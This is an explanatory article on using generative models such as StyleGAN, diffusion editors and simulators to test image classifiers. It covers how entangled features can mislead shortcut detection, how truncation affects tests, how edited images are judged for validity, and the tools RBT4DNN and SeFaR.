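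In one of two repairs to their models, Träuble and colleagues used labels for only 100 images to fit a linear function that recovered the two features from the two entangled numbers. This lowered the entanglement score for the strongly correlated 3D scenes from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly more, to 0.15. A tester could try something similar with two style channels that both affect glasses and eyebrows, but would then have to move both channels to change one feature.

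The other repair changes the training. The team trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single feature, without saying which one, and the models often separated the features perfectly. StyleGAN's portraits don't come in such pairs. Neighbouring video frames could provide some for features such as smiles and head pose, but not for the shape of a person's cheekbones.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that a model cannot store correlated features in statistically independent parts of its latent vector, even with labels for every image. If older people wear glasses more often, an accurate record of who wears glasses also carries some information about age. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. The part of the vector for glasses may be correlated with age across all faces, but among people who all wear glasses, or who all do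 not, it should carry no further information about age.

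## What does a verdict mean when features change together?

A test pair gives one number, the change in the classifier's logit. If two features changed between the images, that number combines both effects, so the tester can blame a feature that had no effect or overlook one that did.

### Blaming the wrong feature

Take an invented glasses detector whose logit depends only on how clearly the glasses show:

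logit = 10g − 4

Here g is 1 for clearly visible glasses and 0 for none. Eyebrows do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect the detector's output. A face with clearly visible glasses gets a logit of 6, or a probability of 99.8%.

The tester now changes a style channel that reshapes the eyebrows and also fades the glasses by a quarter, so that g falls to 0.75. The logit falls from 6 to 3.5, which still gives a probability of 97%. But this is a 42% drop, and Detect counts any drop of more than 40% as influential. Detect then uses a vision-language model (VLM) to check whether the glasses have appeared or disappeared. The VLM's output is correct: the glasses are still there. Detect therefore labels the channel spurious. Someone comparing the two pictures to identify the shortcut will probably say "eyebrows", because they changed most visibly.

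Each step in this chain worked, and the channel does lower the logit while leaving the glasses in place. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the eyebrows are a spurious feature, because the definition of a spurious feature covers only pairs of images that differ in that feature alone.

When the classifier is less certain about a face, a much fainter side effect can produce the same false verdict. If the glasses are only half visible, with g at 0.5, the logit is 1 and the threshold is 0.4. A drop in g of just over 0.04 is then enough, and few people would notice it.

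Something similar may have affected the published results. Chen and colleagues list both frame style and eyebrow height among their ResNet50 detector's leading spurious features. If any of the eyebrow channels also altered the frames, the frames could explain some or all of the eyebrow effect. The paper doesn't list each channel's side effects, so this remains possible.

### Missing a real dependence

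A second invented detector does rely on eyebrows:

logit = 10g − 3b − 4

Here b is the change in eyebrow thickness, which starts at 0. On a face with g at 0.75, the logit is 3.5 and the threshold is 1.4. Thickening the eyebrows alone by one unit would lower the logit by 3, and Detect would rightly report a shortcut. But if the available channel also darkens the frames, raising g to 1, the darker frames add 2.5 to the logit. It then falls by only 0.5, and Detect discards the channel.

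Trying the opposite direction, as AttFind does, would not help. Thinner eyebrows would add 3 to the logit and paler frames would subtract 2.5, for a net rise of 0.5. Screening might also drop the channel before this stage, because it ranks channels by their net effect on the logit, which is small here.

This may have happened in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, which used generated faces to test two gender classifiers. When the researchers lengthened the hair on a male face, the generator often added a beard as well. The classifiers did not make more errors on men with longer hair, and the paper suggests the beards as a likely reason. The long hair may have pushed the prediction towards "female" while the beard pushed it back towards "male".

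### Detect's rule for small side effects

No generator separates features perfectly, so Chen and colleagues count a channel as relevant if a step in it clearly changes a task-relevant feature, and they ignore any small incidental changes. For example, a channel that removes the glasses is still relevant if it also alters the eyebrows slightly.

The rule prevents one kind of false alarm. A good detector's logit should fall sharply when the glasses disappear, but without the rule, a tester might attribute the drop to the eyebrows because they moved too. Other mixed changes can still mislead the tester.

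| Obvious change | Side effect | Detect's label | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses disappear | eyebrows change | relevant | a real reliance on eyebrows stays hidden |
| Eyebrows change | glasses fade | spurious | the eyebrows get the blame for the faded glasses |
| Eyebrows change | face widens | spurious | the tester names the wrong shortcut |

The error in the first row can carry over into Detect's second round, which searches for faces near the decision boundary. A detector that relies on eyebrows might switch to "no glasses" while the glasses are still clearly visible. The VLM would label that face "glasses", and Detect would record a failure to generalise, although the cause was the eyebrow shortcut.

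The rule also doesn't define "small". People judge a side effect by how much the picture changes, but the verdict depends on how much the logit changes. In the first invented example, a fade that many people would call minor accounted for the whole drop.

### Channels with two labels?

In the table where Chen and colleagues compare their two glasses detectors, the relevant and spurious channels for each detector add up to more than the number of channels selected. This mismatch is puzzling, and it bears on the problem of features changing together.

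| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channels | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant plus spurious | 104 | 95 |
| Excess over selected channels | 10 | 35 |

One reading is that some channels received both labels. If every selected channel received at least one label, 10 of ResNet50's 94 channels and 35 of SWAG ViT's 60 were labeled both relevant and spurious. A channel could get both labels if changing it removed the glasses from one face but changed only the eyebrows on another, or if the VLM judged similar changes differently. Only four of SWAG ViT's channels would then be purely relevant and 21 purely spurious, so the label would depend on the face for most of its channels.

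An overlap would also change the relevance ratios. The reported values of 0.65 and 0.41 come from dividing by 104 and 95, which would count the overlapping channels twice. Dividing by the 94 and 60 selected channels gives 0.72 and 0.65, which would shrink the gap between the detectors from 0.24 to 0.07. If only purely relevant channels counted, the ratios would be 0.62 and 0.07, a gap of 0.55. The order of the detectors stays the same, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how the overlap is handled.

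Alternatively, the table may contain an error. According to Chen and colleagues, a majority vote gives each channel a single label, which should make an overlap impossible. The numbers of excluded items also suggest an error. The analysis dropped channels that were influential on only one input, so each dropped channel should account for exactly one dropped input. But the table implies 142 dropped channels and 133 dropped inputs for ResNet50, and 390 dropped channels and 356 dropped inputs for SWAG ViT. If the true numbers of selected channels were 104 and 95, the numbers of dropped channels would be 132 and 355, each one less than the number of dropped inputs.

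That near match is suggestive but does not rule out an overlap. A channel might be counted once for each label in the totals of 236 and 450, but only once in the 94 and 60. Chen and colleagues say their replication package contains the complete results, so a list of channels and labels from it should settle the question. Until someone checks, the ratios are weak evidence about how much the two detectors differ.

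### Measuring the side effects of each pair

If the effects of the features simply add up, the change in the logit for one pair is

Δlogit = β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the amount one feature changed, and each β is the classifier's sensitivity to that feature. Detect measures only the left-hand side. To find the β for eyebrows, a tester has to measure the other changes, prevent them, or collect enough varied pairs to separate their effects.

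Attribute dependency measures how far an edit moves the logits of other attribute classifiers, and a tester could compute it for every test pair. The tester might reject an eyebrow pair if any unrelated attribute moved by more than a tenth of its standard deviation. This check should use absolute changes. The formula that Wu and colleagues give averages the changes without absolute-value signs, so taken literally it would let a rise in one attribute offset a fall in another.

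This mostly takes computing time. Wu and colleagues ran 31 attribute classifiers on 500,000 generated images to find the standard deviations, and a tester would have to do the same once for each generator. After that, for each pair, the tester only has to run the 31 classifiers once per image.

For a glasses detector, though, the most important check is whether the glasses changed, and the natural way to test this is with another glasses classifier. If the second classifier's logit also falls, the glasses may have faded, or both classifiers may rely on eyebrows. The attribute classifiers in Wu and colleagues' study and both detectors that Chen and colleagues tested were trained on CelebA, so a shared shortcut is quite possible. The measure also misses any feature that has no classifier, such as frame thickness.

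Chen and colleagues do not report measuring attribute dependency. Luo and colleagues made a related check of their ZOOM edits with CLIP.

### Control pairs

Wu and colleagues used control pairs in which only the generator's noise inputs change. Each such pair requires one extra image and one extra classifier run, so a tester could easily make twenty for every face.

Such controls can reveal when a verdict rests on random texture, but not when it rests on entanglement, because redrawing the noise does not reproduce a channel's side effects. If the controls in the first invented example moved the logit by 0.1, the drop of 2.5 would stand out, and the tester would blame the eyebrows with more confidence than before.

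A control image with the glasses faded by a quarter and the eyebrows unchanged would expose the mistake, because its logit would also be 2.5 lower. To make one, the tester needs a channel that changes only the glasses and a way to match the amount of fading. Chen and colleagues report no such control pairs.

### Cancelling side effects with several channels

A tester can move a second channel to try to cancel a side effect instead of measuring it. Suppose a full step in channel A changes the eyebrows by 1 and the glasses by −0.25, while a full step in channel B changes the eyebrows by 0.1 and the glasses by 0.5. Combining a full step in A with half a step in B changes the eyebrows by 1.05 and leaves the glasses unchanged. The first invented detector's logit would stay at 6, and Detect would correctly find nothing.

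*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* did this with directions that combine many latent numbers, so the idea has been tried in classifier testing. The researchers fitted a linear model for each attribute to human labels of 5,000 generated faces. Each model gives a direction n along which its attribute increases fastest. They then adjusted every direction until it was at right angles to the directions of all the other attributes. With two attributes and directions of length 1, the adjustment is

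v = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

For example, suppose the hair-length direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). One unit along the hair direction also moves the gender score by 0.6. The adjusted direction is (0.64, −0.48), which leaves the gender score unchanged but moves the hair score by only 0.64. To get the full change in hair length, the tester has to move by (1, −0.75), a quarter longer than the original step. Removing side effects can therefore push a face further from the ones the generator normally produces.

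The adjustment stopped shorter hair from making faces look more masculine. It hardly changed the direction for skin colour, which was already almost at right angles to the others. But a linear correction that is right on average can still fail on particular faces. This one was incomplete, since beards appeared with longer hair even though facial hair was one of the labelled attributes.

Making the same adjustment in style space would mean changing several channels at once. This is less convenient than changing one, but that matters little if the tester wants a verdict about a feature. Finding the right mixture of channels is harder, because a channel's effect varies from face to face. Wu and colleagues leave the search for directions that combine several style channels to future work.

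### Asking people about every feature

For the face-analysis benchmark, people annotated every test image, and the researchers used those annotations instead of assuming that the adjusted directions had produced the intended values. In one case, the generator was meant to produce a woman but the annotators saw a man, so the image counted as a man.

The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each image five times for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. Including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, there were 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,240 at 1.2 cents each and took about ten hours to collect.

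A regression then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the classifiers' errors while holding the other annotated attributes constant. The same method can separate the effect of eyebrows from that of glasses in the first invented example, using changes in the logit instead of errors.

| Pair | Eyebrow change | Glasses change | Logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.10 | −1.0 |
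| 3 | 2 | −0.10 | −1.0 |

Pairs 2 and 3 differ in the eyebrows but have the same effect on the logit, so the eyebrows contribute nothing and the glasses account for all of the changes, at 10 per unit. The tester can separate the two features only because they changed in different proportions. If the tester had used one channel at several step sizes, and the glasses had always faded by 0.25 for each unit of eyebrow change, a detector that relied only on eyebrows would fit the data just as well. The tester therefore needs pairs from several channels, or from faces on which the same channel behaves differently.

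The benchmark paper gives three conditions for reading the regression as cause and effect. The features' effects must be roughly additive, the annotations must cover every feature that matters, and the regression must leave out any feature that the tested feature influences. Because of the last condition, a tester who wants to measure the full effect of looking older cannot hold wrinkles constant.

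The annotations changed the conclusion about the two gender classifiers. On photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. In the regression on the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all mattered. The researchers trace the difference to the photographs, in which almost no light-skinned women had short hair. Hair length probably explains part of the apparent effect of skin colour.

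However, the generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the annotations, so they could not adjust for it in the regression. They point out that earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women in particular. If so, the earrings may have offset some of the errors that skin colour would otherwise have caused, which would make the finding of a negligible effect less secure.

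Annotators can also miss faint changes. They rated single images on scales of three to six levels, so glasses that faded by a quarter might well get the same rating. Annotators would probably catch more if they saw the two images of a pair side by side and were asked to list every difference.

Annotation should be affordable for someone testing a glasses detector. Chen and colleagues' analysis kept 199 spurious inputs across the two detectors. With their originals, that makes at most 398 images, and collecting five ratings for each of eight features per image would cost about $190 at the benchmark's rate. These ratings would check the faults that Detect reported. To look for dependences hidden by cancellation, the tester would also have to annotate a sample of the pairs that Detect discarded.

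## Do the generated images represent the inputs a classifier will meet?

Even if every style channel controlled exactly one feature, so that a tester could trust the verdict on every test pair, the verdicts would still be about generated faces, while the glasses detector has to work on photographs. A StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ generates portraits like those in FFHQ, with one large, upright face in the centre. Tests on these portraits don't cover the faces a door camera records, which are small, tilted, blurred or lit by a street lamp.

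Testers can reduce the mismatch by training the generator on the classifier's own data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their generators this way, and Maryam and colleagues used each classifier's training set to train or fine-tune every generator in their benchmark. But then the generator and the classifier have the same gaps in their training data. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, the classifier may learn to rely on grass, and the generator learns to generate cows on grass. To expose the classifier's reliance on grass, the tester needs images of cows in other settings, such as on a beach, which the generator has had few examples to learn from.

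### Features that rarely appear

Wu and colleagues left nine of the 40 CelebA attributes out of their measurements because their face generator didn't produce them often enough. The nine were baldness, moustaches, necklaces, pale skin, rosy cheeks, narrow eyes, oval faces, pointed noses and blur. For a glasses detector, the most serious omission may be blur, because blur can hide a thin frame.

These attributes are rare but not necessarily absent. The cut-off was 5%, and an attribute on 3% of faces would still appear on 15,000 of the 500,000 faces in that study. But classifier tests use far fewer faces. Chen and colleagues started from 88 for each glasses detector. If 1% of generated faces were blurred, the chance that 88 random faces included no blurred ones would be 0.99⁸⁸, or about 41%.

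If a test finds no fault, the tester can conclude only that none appeared among the features this generator varies, on the kinds of face it produces. Starting from more random faces helps test rare features, but not features the generator cannot produce.

A tester can look for such gaps by running attribute classifiers on a few thousand generated images and on a sample of photographs from the place where the detector will be used. A large difference in how often an attribute appears suggests a gap. Like attribute dependency, this comparison misses any attribute that has no classifier.

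### From portraits to a thousand kinds of object

For several years, StyleGAN worked well only on narrow subjects such as faces, cars or bedrooms. Wehrheim and colleagues point out that GANs usually learned a single category to keep image quality high, so they couldn't be used to explain a classifier with many classes. An older generator, BigGAN, covered ImageNet's thousand classes, but it has no counterpart to StyleGAN's W space, on which most editing methods depend.

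Unlike portraits, ImageNet's photographs do not share a layout. A StyleGAN2 trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) of 49.2, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN. In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) attributed the poor result to the training procedure, whereas some researchers had suspected that StyleGAN's design was too restrictive for such varied images. They started from StyleGAN3 and made the following changes one after another, measuring the FID at 128 by 128 pixels after a fixed amount of training.

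| Change | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, unchanged | 53.6 |
| Discriminators judge features computed by a fixed, pretrained network; z shrinks from 512 numbers to 64 | 23.0 |
| Each class starts from a description computed by a pretrained network | 20.9 |
| Training starts at 16 by 16 pixels and adds layers step by step | 19.5 |
| A vision transformer supplies a second set of features | 12.4 |
| A pretrained classifier rewards images of the intended class | 12.2 |

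The first change brought the largest gain. The smaller z helps because natural images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. One estimate for ImageNet is about 40 dimensions, so 512 random numbers are highly redundant and make the mapping network's task harder early in training. Starting small hardly changed the FID in this comparison, but it greatly reduced training time at high resolutions.

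The finished StyleGAN-XL model has an FID of 2.30 at 256 by 256 pixels, better than BigGAN and the diffusion models in the comparison. Its recall, an estimate of the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, is 0.53, above BigGAN's 0.28 but below the 0.63 of the most varied diffusion model. By this estimate, nearly half of ImageNet's photographs have no close equivalent among StyleGAN-XL's images.

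The last change in the table rewards the generator for images that a pretrained classifier recognises easily. Testers are looking for images that a classifier gets wrong, and the reward could make these rarer, particularly if the classifier under test resembles the one used in training.

StyleGAN-XL is also harder to edit. Sauer and colleagues found good edits in W noticeably easier to make with StyleGAN2, although methods that work in style space tended to give better results. They illustrate this with directions for "smile", "no stripes" and "big eyes". A tester with an ImageNet classifier can now get a suitable generator, but would have to measure the side effects of changing its channels from scratch.

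### Trading variety for image quality

Even a generator that has learned a rare feature may not show it if the tester applies truncation. With w̄ as the average vector, the truncated vector is:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation changes nothing at ψ = 1, and at ψ = 0 it makes every random vector produce the same average image. Unusual generated images have more flaws because the training data contained few examples like them.

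The lost variety is mostly in rare features. Suppose a feature appears only when w lies more than two standard deviations from the average in one direction, and w is normally distributed along that direction. About 2.3% of untruncated images show the feature. At ψ = 0.7, the value Chen and colleagues used for faces, w has to lie more than 2.86 standard deviations away before truncation, and the share drops to 0.2%. At ψ = 0.5, their value for cars, it is 0.003%.

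Truncation also makes a test step larger relative to the normal variation between faces. The styles are s = Mw + b, so moving w towards its average moves every style channel towards its own average by the same factor. At ψ = 0.7, each channel's standard deviation shrinks to 70% of its usual value. Detect's step stays at 10, so it becomes about 1.4 times as large relative to that standard deviation.

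Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what truncation does to tests near a decision boundary. They used StyleGAN2 generators for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, and compared two ways of changing a classifier's answer:

- Mixing starts from an image truncated to a chosen level and blends its styles with those of a rival class, as Mimicry does. A binary search finds the smallest blend that changes the prediction.
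- Truncation alone starts from an untruncated image that the classifier gets right, then lowers ψ step by step until the prediction changes.

They also tried an adaptive version of mixing, which lowers ψ separately for each starting image until the image passes an automatic check. This keeps images that a tester would otherwise discard. For each setting, they collected 25 images with a changed prediction, and two people judged whether each one was still a valid example of its original class, which would mean that the classifier had made a real mistake.

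| Setting | Digits: valid, of 25 | Starts per valid image | Clothing: valid, of 25 | Starts per valid image | CIFAR-10: valid, of 25 | Starts per valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 46 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 21 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 26 | 25 | 21 | 16 | 7 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Truncation alone | 19 | 26 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 17 |

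Merabishvili and colleagues recommend moderate truncation (ψ of about 0.6). The digit results support this, with valid images rising from 11 to 20. On CIFAR-10 the increase was only four images out of 25, which could easily be chance, and on clothing nearly every image was already valid without truncation. Variety fell as expected, with the average perceptual difference between valid images dropping by 26% for digits, 29% for clothing and 20% for CIFAR-10 between no truncation and ψ = 0.5.

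The paper is inconsistent about which method finds faults more efficiently. Mixing is described as more efficient in the abstract, but truncation alone is in the discussion of the results. In the table, the most efficient method depends on the dataset. Truncation alone needed the fewest starting images for clothing, adaptive mixing for digits, and mixing at ψ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

Lowering the truncation parameter ψ can make a classifier fail without any other edit. This is surprising because truncation makes images more typical, and typical images should be easy to classify. In one example, the classifier gave the intended answer at ψ = 1, where people could not recognise the digit, and a wrong answer at ψ = 0.55, where they could. A tester who reports a failure rate should therefore also report ψ.

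Truncation doesn't always improve image quality. Sauer and colleagues found that truncating StyleGAN-XL did not increase precision, the estimated share of generated images that look like real ones. A tester who truncates that model may lose variety without making the images more realistic.

### When a step goes too far

Truncation only makes the starting image more typical, so a large enough step in one channel can still produce an image that doesn't look like a face. The synthesis network learned to handle a certain range of styles during training, and the discriminator never corrected its output for styles outside that range.

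Riccio and Tonella saw a possible case of this when they compared two tools that use BigGAN to make pictures of pizza. One tool, Feature Perturbations, keeps the values inside the generator within the range observed in training, and assessors accepted all 20 of its pictures as real-world objects. The other, SINVAD, has no such limit. The two assessors agreed on only ten of its 20 pictures and accepted six of those. Riccio and Tonella think the missing limit probably explains the difference, but the tools also change different parts of the generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect.

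In all their generators, Maryam and colleagues clamped the latent numbers, resetting any that left its training range to the nearest end of that range. A tester could do the same in style space by recording the lowest and highest value of each channel over many random faces. But clamping limits each number separately, so it still allows unusual combinations. For example, the grey-hair channel could have a value that is normal for a 70-year-old while all the other styles describe a child, a face the generator may never have produced even though every number is within its range.

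A test that excluded all unusual combinations of features would miss shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on one still gets the familiar combinations right. The tester needs combinations that are rare in the training data but possible in a photograph, and can't identify these from the latent values alone.

Starting from a suitable face also helps. When Wu and colleagues measured side effects, they ranked faces from strongest to weakest on the target attribute and edited only the third quarter. They excluded the last quarter because edits to those faces were less likely to look realistic. Their published measurements of side effects therefore don't cover the faces that would have needed the largest changes.

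### Do people still recognise the label?

Someone has to check that the edited images are still usable. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since an altered photograph of a dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal.

In a study of five test generators, 220 human assessors and two automatic validators judged the images. Each validator uses a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's data and rejects an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time.

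On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including those that people rejected as not showing any real object. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough edges and textures to rebuild almost anything. On handwritten digits, one validator was too strict, accepting only 35% of DeepXplore's images, while people accepted 81%. DeepXplore had lightened the black background, which people ignored, but the validator's training data had no such backgrounds. Neither validator checks whether an image has kept its original label.

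Maryam and colleagues' later benchmark used only human judgements, from 364 assessors. They began with 100 generated images per model and task, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and altered the rest until the classifier's prediction changed. The table shows the results for the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as usable if both assessors found it valid and it kept its label.

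| Task | Valid, VAE | Valid, GAN | Valid, diffusion | Usable, VAE | Usable, GAN | Usable, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 40% | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 39% | 36% | 23% | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 100% | 84% | 94% | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizza | 80% | 87% | 100% | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The percentages can mislead without the counts. All of the VAE's teddy bear images were valid, but only 14 of its 100 starting images were good enough for the classifier to recognise, and those produced just nine usable tests. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, possibly because it was trained on colour images and had to adapt to greyscale ones.

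Larger steps made images less valid in some cases and more valid in others. For teddy bears, validity was higher with the larger step in all three models, but for the diffusion model's house numbers it fell from 39% to 23%. A tester therefore can't assume that a small step will keep images valid, and has to check them.

The two studies also count validity differently. Riccio and Tonella exclude images on which the assessors disagreed, while Maryam and colleagues include them in the total. Riccio and Tonella's 90% validity for SINVAD's house-number images is 67 of the 74 on which the assessors agreed. It would be 67% by Maryam and colleagues' method.

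None of these figures applies directly to single-channel edits of faces, because the benchmark used BigGAN and a small convolutional GAN, and its search changed the whole latent vector. The closest human evidence for style-space edits comes from the ZOOM study, in which over 90% of the edited faces kept their label, a much higher rate than most in the table. But a valid face that keeps its label shows only that the detector made a real mistake. It doesn't show that a camera will ever record such a face.

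### Starting from a real photograph

Testers can get closer to real inputs by editing photographs taken where the classifier will be used. StyleGAN cannot take a photograph directly as input, so the tester must first find latent numbers that reproduce it. The standard method, latent optimisation, starts with some set of numbers and generates an image from them. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference between the image and the photograph, and repeats the process up to a few thousand times.

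The tester can fit a photograph by adjusting the numbers in W, W+ or S, and Wu and colleagues tried all three. Fitting in S reproduced the photograph most accurately, followed by W+ and then W. The order was reversed for edits. Faces fitted in W still looked natural after an edit, while the same edit produced obvious artefacts in faces fitted in S.

Both results arise because the optimisation can set 9,088 numbers freely in S. It can therefore match details that no single w would produce, but the generator may never have used the resulting combination of styles in training, and changing one channel can spoil the picture. In W, the styles always fit together, but the face may only resemble the person in the photograph.

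As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to estimate the styles from a photograph. Because it learned from many faces, its estimates tend to stay near the combinations that the generator normally uses. They trained it on images only 128 pixels wide because they had limited computing power, and its reconstructions looked like heavily compressed pictures. They then ran latent optimisation in S for just 50 steps, starting from the encoder's estimate. This removed the artefacts without moving far from the estimate, and the edited faces looked natural.

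The method also worked on photographs from CelebA-HQ, which neither the encoder nor the generator had seen in training. But the evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often the method fails or whether a classifier responds the same way to the reconstruction and the photograph.

Photographs of varied subjects are harder to fit. Sauer and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL to fit ImageNet photographs in W and reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.5 decibels, compared with 10.8 for BigGAN. At 13.5 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about a fifth of the full brightness range. They got almost exact copies with pivotal tuning, which first fits w and then adjusts the generator's weights until that w reproduces the photograph. The method penalizes changes to the generator's other images, but a tester would still have a slightly different generator for each photograph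 and would need to recheck a channel's side effects each time.

Whatever the method, the tester should compare the edited image with the reconstruction, not with the photograph. Suppose a detector gives a photograph a logit of 3.0, its reconstruction 2.2 and the edited version 1.7. Measured from the photograph, the drop is 43%, enough for the channel to count as influential under Detect. But the edit lowered the logit by only 0.5, or 23%, and the rest of the drop came from details lost in the reconstruction. StylEx trains its encoder and generator to keep the change in logit caused by reconstruction small for one particular classifier. With an ordinary StyleGAN2, the tester can measure this change by reconstructing a hundred photographs from the door camera and comparing each photograph's logit with its reconstruction's. The photographs with the largest differences contain something that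 affects the detector and that the generator did not reproduce.

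## Do diffusion models and simulators control single features better?

Some side effects of style channels come from StyleGAN's layered design, and others from correlations in the training photographs, such as the one between age and glasses. Diffusion models also learn from photographs, so they could change correlated features together. A simulator avoids this by computing each image from 3D models of the objects in a scene.

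### How testers steer a diffusion model

At each step of making an image, a diffusion model's network predicts the noise to remove. Many models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

A text prompt influences every one of these steps. The model converts the prompt into vectors, and its cross-attention layers use them when predicting the noise. For finer control, developers can add a ControlNet, a trainable copy of part of the denoising network. They train the copy on images paired with a prompt and a control signal, such as a map showing which pixels are road. The original network stays fixed, and each of its layers receives a correction from the copy:

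z′ = F(z) + γ × G(z + c)

Here z is the layer's input, F is the original layer, G is its copy, c is the control signal in a suitable format, and γ is the strength of the correction. Training starts with γ at zero, so the copy has no effect at first.

Unlike a style channel, neither method gives the tester a single number that scales one feature map. The network must infer which parts of the picture the prompt refers to, and it can get this wrong. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced how a diffusion model coloured the cup in "a red apple and a blue cup" and found weak signals for red among the influences on the cup's colour. Amplifying these signals turned the cup red in three out of five images, but in the other two the background changed colour instead.

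*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that after researchers removed a concept from a model, its attributes appeared more than half the time on concepts that should have stayed the same. This happened with every removal method they used. Both experiments show that diffusion models can mix up features too, although neither edited a single feature of a finished image.

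For faces, *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) compared how well several editing methods followed an instruction and preserved the person's identity. TF-ICON scored 0.68 for following the instruction and 0.87 for preserving identity. DragFlow, which blocks all changes outside a chosen region, scored 0.55 and 0.98. Such blocking would help a tester edit the eyebrows without changing the chin, but it would not protect the upper rim of the glasses if the rim lies inside the region.

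### Tests from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) used a text-steered diffusion model to test requirements written as sentences. For example, if a person is wearing eyeglasses and has black hair, the classifier shall answer "eyeglasses". The "if" clause, or precondition, becomes the prompt, and the rest, the postcondition, becomes the test oracle.

Prompting the existing model Flux for road scenes produced oncoming traffic and camera angles that didn't match the training data, so the team fine-tuned it separately for each requirement on images that met the precondition. This took 77 minutes on average for faces. Across 19 requirements, 91.9% of the new images met their precondition, according to classifiers trained to check this.

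Distances were harder to control. One requirement was that a car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The team inspected 30 images on which the driving model had failed, and every one showed a vehicle that was too close. The training images for this requirement included vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. After the team removed those images and trained again, only one of 1,000 tests failed.

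RBT4DNN makes a new image for each test, so it doesn't produce before-and-after pairs. If a glasses detector fails on people with hats, the cause may be the hats or some other difference in the faces.

### SeFaR's tree of features

SeFaR, a later tool from some of the same researchers, edits existing images instead (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026, *SEFAR*). It is meant to find features that change a model's behaviour even though they are irrelevant to the requirement. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, so the colour of that vehicle should make no difference.

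The tester first writes a tree of features, from broad to narrow. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, type branches into truck, bus and sedan, and colour branches into black, green and blue. The tester marks whether the options exclude one another, as vehicle types do, or can occur together. A placeholder in a branch lets SeFaR add features that the tester did not list. The tester must leave out any feature that the requirement depends on.

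SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. Take images that meet the precondition and on which the model behaves correctly.
2. Choose a feature, starting with the broadest, and use the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit to change it. The prompt instructs the editor to preserve the rest of the scene.
3. Run the model on the edited images and keep the pairs in which its output now violates the requirement.
4. Use a VLM to describe how the two images in each pair differ. This is a form of visual question answering.
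5. Group similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and test the most common ones separately in the next round.

In one case, the "blue" group covered 69% of the image pairs. The editor might choose blue just as often when the model behaves correctly, so this figure alone doesn't show that blue causes failures. The next round tests this by making edits to blue and measuring how often the model fails on them. SeFaR also found teal this way, though teal was not in the original tree.

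Mozumder and colleagues created 1,000 tests for each feature by editing 100 images ten times each. The driving model, trained on images of a simulated town, controls speed and steering. The Mars model marks large rocks in photographs from NASA rovers.

| Requirement | What the edit changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate with a vehicle close ahead | vehicle to green | 39.7% |
| | vehicle to blue | 11.3% |
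| | vehicle to a truck | 10.5% |
| | vehicle to a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane ahead is clear | whole background | 63.7% |
| | lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | whole background | 90.3% |
| | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | weather to a dust storm | 2.4% |
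| | weather to strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

The table gives little support for Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes amplify the model's weaknesses. If lighting and the traffic light pole caused failures independently, changing both would produce about 48% failures, close to the observed 51.3%. A green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle in general.

The Mars result shows a weakness in searching from broad features to narrow ones. When the instruction was only to change the weather, the editor mostly produced strong winds, and no test failed. The dust storm failures appeared only when the team tested each kind of weather separately. SeFaR can drop a broad feature if the model seems robust to it, and doing so here would have hidden this fault.

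### What SeFaR checks about its edits

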